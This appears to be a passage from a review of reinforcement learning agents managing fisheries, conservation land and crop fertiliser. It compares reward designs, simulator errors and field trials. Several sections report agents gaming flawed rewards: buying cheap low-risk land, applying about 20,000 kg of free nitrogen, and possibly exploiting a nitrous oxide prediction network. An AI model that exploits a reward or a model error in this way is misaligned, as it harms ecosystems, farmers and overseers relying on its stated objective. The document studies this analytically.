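Fishery managers had a narrow objective, maximum sustainable yield, long before they had learning agents. It is the largest catch that a fish population can replace year after year. In the simplest model, it occurs when the population is at half its natural size, where it grows fastest. *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) describes maximum sustainable yield as the traditional basis of fishery management and notes that critics consider it inadequate for populations that vary across places, years and species. The paper also mentions the collapse of cod off Newfoundland in the early 1990s. People managed that fishery, so the collapse isn't evidence about learning agents, but it indicates how much damage bad harvest decisions can do.

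*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a toy fishery with an agent that considers only the current year's catch. The agent takes 1.5 units a year, the most the simulation allows, although the maximum sustainable yield is 1. If growth follows the standard logistic curve without random variation, a natural stock of 10 units is gone in about 14 years, after a total catch of about 20 units. A steady catch of 1 unit a year exceeds that total after about 20 years and can continue.

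An agent that looks further ahead can protect the fish without being rewarded for it. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta lakes. In most years few young fish survive, but about one year in 40 produces 10 to 30 times the usual number. The researchers scored each harvest rule over 1,000 simulated years under three rewards.

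The first reward was total catch. One of the best rules closes the fishery when the survey finds less than 0.42 kilograms of fish per hectare, and takes up to 63% of the catchable fish when it finds more than 2.13. Taking a constant 13% every year catches only 6% less over the long run. The neural-network agents did about as well as the best rule, and one fished in pulses. Very different fishing patterns therefore earn nearly the same reward, even though a closed season could ruin a business that depends on a steady catch.

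The second reward raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, which favours steady catches. Catching 10 units one year and none the next earns 4.0 points, while catching 5 in both years earns 5.3. Under this reward, the optimised rules all moved towards taking a similar share each year, about 12 or 13%. A default rule based on Canadian government guidance, which closes the fishery at low stocks, scored 9% less than taking a constant share.

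The third reward counted only fish older than ten years, as trophy anglers might. An agent that could observe the average weight of the fish learned to wait after a good breeding year until the fish born that year had grown, then take about three-quarters of the catchable fish in a short burst. It left long gaps between harvests and earned about 30% more than the other rules.

The steady rule and the rule with closures produce almost the same total catch, so even a modest reward for steadiness could change the policy with little loss of catch. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues draw a similar lesson for US fisheries, where the law gives priority to yield but managers may still be able to pursue other goals. Their agents have managed fish only in simulations, which leave out other species in the lake.

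### Protecting land, species or money

In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) directly compared three rewards for conservation. They trained an agent to choose which areas to protect on a limited budget while human activity and climate change threatened the species living there. They then compared the results with random choices over 250 simulations.

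When rewarded for preventing extinctions, the agent did 26% better than random at protecting species. When rewarded for the economic value of surviving species, such as the price of timber, it cut species losses by only 10.9%. When rewarded for protected area, it protected 27.6% more land but lost 13.6% more species than random choices did. The difference in species losses varied so much between simulations that it was not statistically significant, but the agent clearly did worse than when it was rewarded for preventing extinctions.

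The agent rewarded for area bought the cheapest land. In the researchers' separate study of Madagascar, land costs more where human disturbance is greater. If the simulated landscapes worked the same way, the agent was protecting the places in least danger. It could raise its reward every year without preventing many extinctions.

This matters because governments often state conservation goals as a share of land. The agent trained to save species chose areas whose species complemented one another, not simply the places with the most species. Neither total area nor a species count for each place would measure this. The Madagascar study used real records of 1,517 tree species to map priorities, but it did not test what happened to the trees.

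### What makes serious damage likely

The omitted quantities differ in whether their loss eventually lowers the agent's own reward:

| Omitted or underpriced quantity | When people can notice | Effect on later reward | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean groundwater | Often years later | None | Slow |
| Indoor comfort | Within hours | None | Within hours |
| Battery health | Over months | Less income | Buy a new battery |
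| Neighbourhood peak | The same day | None on a fixed tariff | Change the schedule |
| Turbine fatigue | Over years | Breakdowns and lost power | Repair |
| Fish stock | Over several years | Smaller catches | Slow and uncertain |
| Species | Sometimes only after extinction | None under an area reward | None |

*Delay* does the most harm when a training episode ends before the consequences arrive. The walleye agents kept enough fish in the lake because an empty lake would have reduced their future catch. Longer episodes can protect battery health in the same way, if training can cope with the length, and they probably protected soil nitrogen in the five-year maize simulations. They do not help with noise or species that never affect the reward.

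Visibility matters because people can intervene when they notice harm. The residents in Indiana noticed the cold by the second day, but people who drink from a well cannot tell which fertiliser dose polluted it. Visibility helps less when the person who notices the harm cannot control the agent, such as a neighbour who hears a wind farm.

A price on the input limits the damage only if using less of the input also reduces the harm. Fertiliser prices reduced leaching in this way. In a house, the price of electricity has the opposite effect, because the agent saves money by letting the house get colder. A policy can therefore be bad even when the input has a price, though a free input explains how a crop agent could apply nearly 20,000 kilograms of nitrogen.

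Reversibility has little influence on whether an agent makes a mistake, but it largely determines how much harm the mistake does. A designer can safely adjust a comfort weight by trial and error, since a bad setting means a few cold evenings, but trial and error would be reckless for a policy that can drive a species to extinction.

The mechanism behind the nitrogen problem therefore also appears outside farming, but the harm is not always as severe. Some simulated policies there are just as extreme, such as never heating a house. The harm measured in operation is much milder, and the clearest case, the house in Indiana, is probably due more to incomplete learning than to the reward. Conservation planning comes closest to the nitrogen problem, because extinctions are hard to detect in time and do not lower a reward based on area.

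## Whether the reward or the simulator is at fault

A crop agent can fail in a real field because its reward leaves something out, or because the field does not behave like the simulator used for training. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, concentrate on the reward. Many applied researchers worry more about the simulator. Baja and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality arguably the biggest limitation of their nitrogen-efficiency experiments. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* warns that controllers tuned on a model may not carry over to a working farm.

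The experiment each group usually runs does not reveal the problem the other group studies. Pan and colleagues calculated the flawed reward and the true reward in the same simulator, so an error in the simulator could not appear as a difference between them. A trial that only compares predicted yields with real ones can show that the simulator is accurate but miss nitrate draining into the groundwater, because nobody measures it.

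### How a simulator error acts like a reward error

An agent in training maximises

simulated return = real return + simulator error

Simulator error does harm only when it varies from one policy to another. It then works like an unintended extra reward term, and the agent moves towards the policies that the error favours.

Suppose the simulator uses 0.08 instead of 0.1 in the invented field's yield formula, 6000 + 40N − 0.1N², so that it overstates yield by 0.02N². An agent rewarded for yield then applies 250 kilograms of nitrogen instead of 200. The simulator predicts a harvest of 11,000 kilograms, but the field produces 9,750. For each combination of reward and simulator, the table gives the dose and the true return, calculated with the earlier charges for fertiliser and leaching.

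| Reward | Wrong simulator | Right simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Yield only | 250 kg, return 5,375 | 200 kg, return 7,000 |
| Yield minus both charges | 135 kg, return 7,993 | 117 kg, return 8,042 |

Here, correcting the reward recovers nearly all of the loss, even in the wrong simulator, because the charges keep the agent away from the high doses where the error is large. Correcting the reward would help much less if the simulator had the right yield curve but recorded no leaching. The leaching charge would then have no effect, and the agent would apply 175 kilograms.

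Real yield models also tend to be least reliable at high doses. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to 53 seasons of wheat at Broadbalk, a long-running experiment in England. The standard deviation of the model's errors was 0.60 tonnes per hectare without fertiliser and 1.49 tonnes at 288 kilograms of nitrogen. An agent seeking the highest predicted yield would search mostly at high doses, where this model is least accurate.

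Large prediction errors do not always lead to poor decisions. When the researchers applied the model to another English site, Woburn, its average error rose from 0.90 to 1.53 tonnes. Yet in the median season there, the recommended dose produced only 0.07 tonnes less grain than the best dose, because yield hardly changes on the flat part of the curve, although leaching does. In the invented field, the faulty simulator reduces the yield agent's harvest by 2.5% and raises leaching by 56%, so anyone who judged the simulator by lost grain would think it was good enough.

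### Nitrogen that never harms the crop

The free-nitrogen agent that Tao and colleagues trained also exposes a weakness in its simulator, DSSAT. In the Florida simulation, the agent applied 19,920 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare without harming the maize. If applied as urea, which is 46% nitrogen, that would be more than 4 kilograms of fertiliser per square metre. In a real field, that much dissolved salt would draw water out of the roots and almost certainly kill the crop. DSSAT's maize model seems to account for this damage far too little or not at all, although one policy in one season is weak evidence about the whole model.

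Simulating crop damage from excess nitrogen would have ruled out the most extreme doses. But because nitrogen cost nothing, the agent would still have had almost no reason to prefer 200 kilograms to the highest dose the crop could survive. Charging the market price for nitrogen was enough by itself to prevent the overdose in the same simulator. The reward was therefore the main fault, although the simulator also removed the last natural limit on the dose by leaving out crop damage.

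### A penalty based on a weak prediction

The nitrous oxide penalty that Wang and colleagues used in Michigan is harder to diagnose. Their version of DSSAT did not predict nitrous oxide, so they trained a neural network to do so on 919 field measurements. Its inputs were rainfall over the past two and seven days, air temperature, and days since the last fertiliser application. It explained 65% of the variation in data held back for testing.

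All the measurements came from a field that received 170 kilograms of nitrogen. For any other amount N, the researchers multiplied the prediction by

e^(0.0073 × (N − 170))

The formula, which comes from separate trials on Midwestern farms, gives 52% of the measured emissions at 80 kilograms of nitrogen and 258% at 300. It adjusts for the amount of nitrogen but not for how the farmer splits it between applications. The field had received one large application, whereas the agents tended to make many small ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

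The agent penalised only for nitrous oxide fertilised less often than the others, and once fertilised separately from irrigation. This may be good practice, because wet soil emits more after fertilising. But the agent may instead have exploited the network, in which each application resets the count of days since fertilising and irrigation counts as rain. Simulation cannot show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same behaviour.

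Real emissions also come in bursts. Daily measurements at the site had a median of 0.002 kilograms per hectare and a maximum of 0.6. That maximum is about two to three times the simulated total for a whole season under any of the three agents. A network that predicts ordinary days well can still get the season's total badly wrong if it misses a few such peaks. The 2025 journal version, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions*, states that limited observations restrict how widely the emission model applies.

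A designer who cares more about nitrous oxide would normally raise its weight in the reward. If the simulator predicts nitrous oxide poorly, the higher weight also increases the agent's reward for exploiting the prediction errors, so correcting the reward this way can worsen the effects of a simulator fault.

### Moving to another soil

Baja and colleagues trained their nitrogen-efficiency agent on one soil, a silty loam at Lelystad, and tested it on clay and sand. The simulator and the reward stayed the same, so the tests isolate the effect of an unfamiliar soil, but they cannot measure the gap between the simulator and a real field. The optimiser in the table is given both the soil and the coming weather.

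| Soil | Policy | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silty loam (home) | Agent | 9.43 | 27 | 43 |
| | Standard schedule | 9.61 | 53 | 45 |
| | Optimiser | 9.73 | 40 | 38 |
| Clay | Agent | 9.88 | 25 | 0.4 |
| | Standard schedule | 10.04 | 46 | 0.8 |
| | Optimiser | 10.01 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Sand | Agent | 7.73 | 55 | 96 |
| | Standard schedule | 8.54 | 78 | 101 |
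| | Optimiser | 8.57 | 40 | 59 |

On sand, the agent's median dose was still 190 kilograms, although the crop could use much less of it. The agent lost 36 kilograms more nitrogen than the optimiser, compared with 5 more on its home soil. Much of that increase probably comes from the unfamiliar soil, though knowing the weather in advance also helps more on sand, where rain quickly washes nitrate away.

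The optimiser itself lost 59 kilograms of nitrogen on sand while meeting the nitrogen-efficiency targets. Better knowledge of the soil would not remove this loss, because the reward does not penalise leaching. Nobody ran an optimiser with a leaching penalty on the same soil, so how much of the loss a policy could avoid is unknown.

Training had varied the amount of nitrogen in the soil at sowing, and the agent coped well with changes in it. Its median score was 0.98 with 5 kilograms and 0.97 with 100, close to the 0.99 of the main test. But the standard schedule, which does not adapt, was almost as steady, so the starting nitrogen may have mattered little. This weakens the apparent support for training on many soils, which Baja and colleagues recommend.

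The agent failed in the extreme rain of 2020 because it chose each dose from current conditions, without a forecast. Neither a better reward nor a more accurate soil model would have given it information about the coming rain.

Tao and colleagues propose varying the simulator's parameters and weather during training, so that a policy that exploits an error in one version does badly in the others. This does not protect against errors that every version shares. If no version includes salt damage, pests or disease, the agent cannot learn to avoid them.

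### What a farmer can measure

Tao and colleagues consider daily leaching one of 16 simulator variables that farmers cannot obtain. A policy does not need it as an input. Without it, their imitation network copied the leaching-penalty agent in Florida so closely that leaching was the same 39 kilograms under both. But the reward depends on the leaching figure at every step, so nobody can calculate the reward on an ordinary farm. The agent therefore cannot learn from its results there, and the farmer cannot check whether the penalty had any effect.

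Nitrogen use efficiency is easier to calculate on a farm, but the agent Baja and colleagues trained on it still observed 20 variables every week, including crop nitrogen uptake and nitrogen losses, which are hard to measure.

In their study of measurement costs, Baja and colleagues charged the agent for each measurement. Every week it chose a nitrogen dose and which of five crop and soil variables to measure. It could also buy an uninformative random number. At realistic prices, leaf area and soil moisture each cost the equivalent of 5 kilograms of wheat, the random number 10, soil nitrogen and crop uptake 20 each, and biomass 25.

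| Price of a measurement (kg of wheat) | Measurements per season | Median yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 144 | 7.86 |
| 10 for each variable | 11 | 7.59 |
| Realistic prices | 12 | 7.46 |
| 60 for each variable | 0.3 | 6.63 |

A fixed schedule without measurements yielded 7.30 tonnes. At realistic prices, the agent yielded 160 kilograms more, but its measurements cost the equivalent of about 77 kilograms, which leaves an advantage of roughly 1%. Yields varied far more than that between seasons.

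The agent measured leaf area and soil moisture about five times a season each, but soil nitrogen only about once in three seasons. Its reward counted grain but not pollution, and it always applied the full 200 kilograms allowed, so it had little use for information about how much nitrate might wash away. A narrow reward can limit what the agent measures as well as what it does, and so remove the information that would reveal the damage.

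When Tao and colleagues added errors of up to 2 degrees to the temperature readings, profit fell by 13.9%. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* found a similar loss of 11.9%, and a loss of less than 1% for errors in soil moisture. These experiments changed the agent's observations but not the simulated crop, so they test how well the agent tolerates sensor errors, not errors in the crop model.

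### Trials outside the simulator

Several early field trials concern irrigation. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023) trained an agent in a soil-water simulator and ran it for 15 days in an almond orchard with six sensing and control nodes. A safety mechanism guarded against conditions the agent had not met in training. The agent used 9.52% less water than a controller based on evapotranspiration, the water that soil and leaves lose to the air. The trees stayed healthy, but the trial was too short to judge the effect on the harvest.

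The review *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* cites a 56-day trial in which a learned policy used 55% less water than manual irrigation. That saving depends heavily on how wasteful the manual irrigation was. *Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks* reports results from two seasons in three regions, with irrigation triggered by a soil moisture forecast rather than a reinforcement learning agent. This method used 12 to 16% less water and raised yields by about 4%.

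Greenhouses are closer to full control. HortiDaily's *NL: Validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* describes a reinforcement learning agent that controlled the climate of a semi-commercial greenhouse and produced a good cucumber crop. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) announces a successor in which growers, an AI algorithm and a digital twin each control one compartment.

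A digital twin is a simulation updated with field observations so that it matches a real crop. Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues (2025), in *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, connected one to a nitrogen-efficiency agent for a winter wheat pilot. Their system uses observations of leaf area and growth stage to adjust four crop parameters. This should improve its growth predictions, but none of the four describes soil nitrogen, so an error in predicted leaching could persist all season. According to Food Ingredients First, the project planned to have a retrofitted tractor carry out the recommendations on wheat in Lithuania.

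Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative fertiliser trials, although their system uses a yield curve and a language model instead of reinforcement learning. In 2024–25 they compared its recommendations with standard practice at five English sites and found no significant difference in yield at any of them. At one site, the system applied 197 kilograms of nitrogen and the agronomist applied 320.

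Grain protein was lower at all five sites, and the difference was significant at four. Bread wheat typically needs 13% protein to earn a premium, and protein rises with nitrogen. The yield curve was good enough to protect the harvest but did not predict protein, so the fault seems to lie more in the objective than in the model.

The next season, growers could report problems and a language model revised the schedule. At two sites the system used 24% and 12.5% less nitrogen than standard practice, with no significant difference in yield or protein. The revisions may not be the reason, because at the site with the 24% cut, protein fell by about the same amount per kilogram of nitrogen saved as the year before. The total drop may have been smaller only because the system cut less fertiliser than it had that year.

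The researchers also logged 18 reasons for changing a schedule. Fourteen concerned weather, machinery or budgets, and three concerned protein. The other was that the language model had treated bread wheat as animal feed, a mistake an agronomist caught the same day. None of the 18 involved the predicted response to nitrogen, but the yield model could still be at fault, because a grower cannot see that a yield curve is wrong until harvest.

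### Telling the two faults apart

The English trials included strips with seven nitrogen rates, from 0 to 300 kilograms. If researchers also measured leaching and emissions at each rate, they could compare the policy's dose with the dose that scores best on the training reward in the real field and the dose that best serves the fuller objective. In the invented field with the wrong simulator, the policy applies 250 kilograms, while the best dose for the yield reward is 200 and the best dose overall is 117. Of the 133 excess kilograms, 50 are due to the simulator and 83 to the reward.

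Poor training can also make the policy's dose differ from the one that maximises its reward. To check for this, the researchers could rerun the simulator with the season's actual weather. If another dose scores higher there too, the agent had not learned to maximise its reward even in simulation. Extra strips with different application dates would let the researchers compare the timing of nitrogen as well as the amount.

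Such a trial would have to record what the agent observed before each decision, along with both the recommended and the applied dose, since growers often change the plan. It would also have to measure grain yield and protein, soil nitrogen at sowing and after harvest, and nitrous oxide, and collect water samples from below the roots through the following winter.

A field trial would also need more plots than usual. At one English site, nitrous oxide emissions averaged 0.62 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare under the recommendation and 0.39 under standard practice, but with six plots per treatment the difference was not statistically significant. Given the variation between plots, a trial would need about 24 plots per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

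Rare seasons are harder to capture in a short trial. At Broadbalk, following the yield model's unadjusted recommendation would have lost 2 to 3 tonnes of grain per hectare in 2002 and 2022, compared with 0.13 in the median season. If two in every 53 years are this bad, a three-year trial has about a one-in-nine chance of including one.
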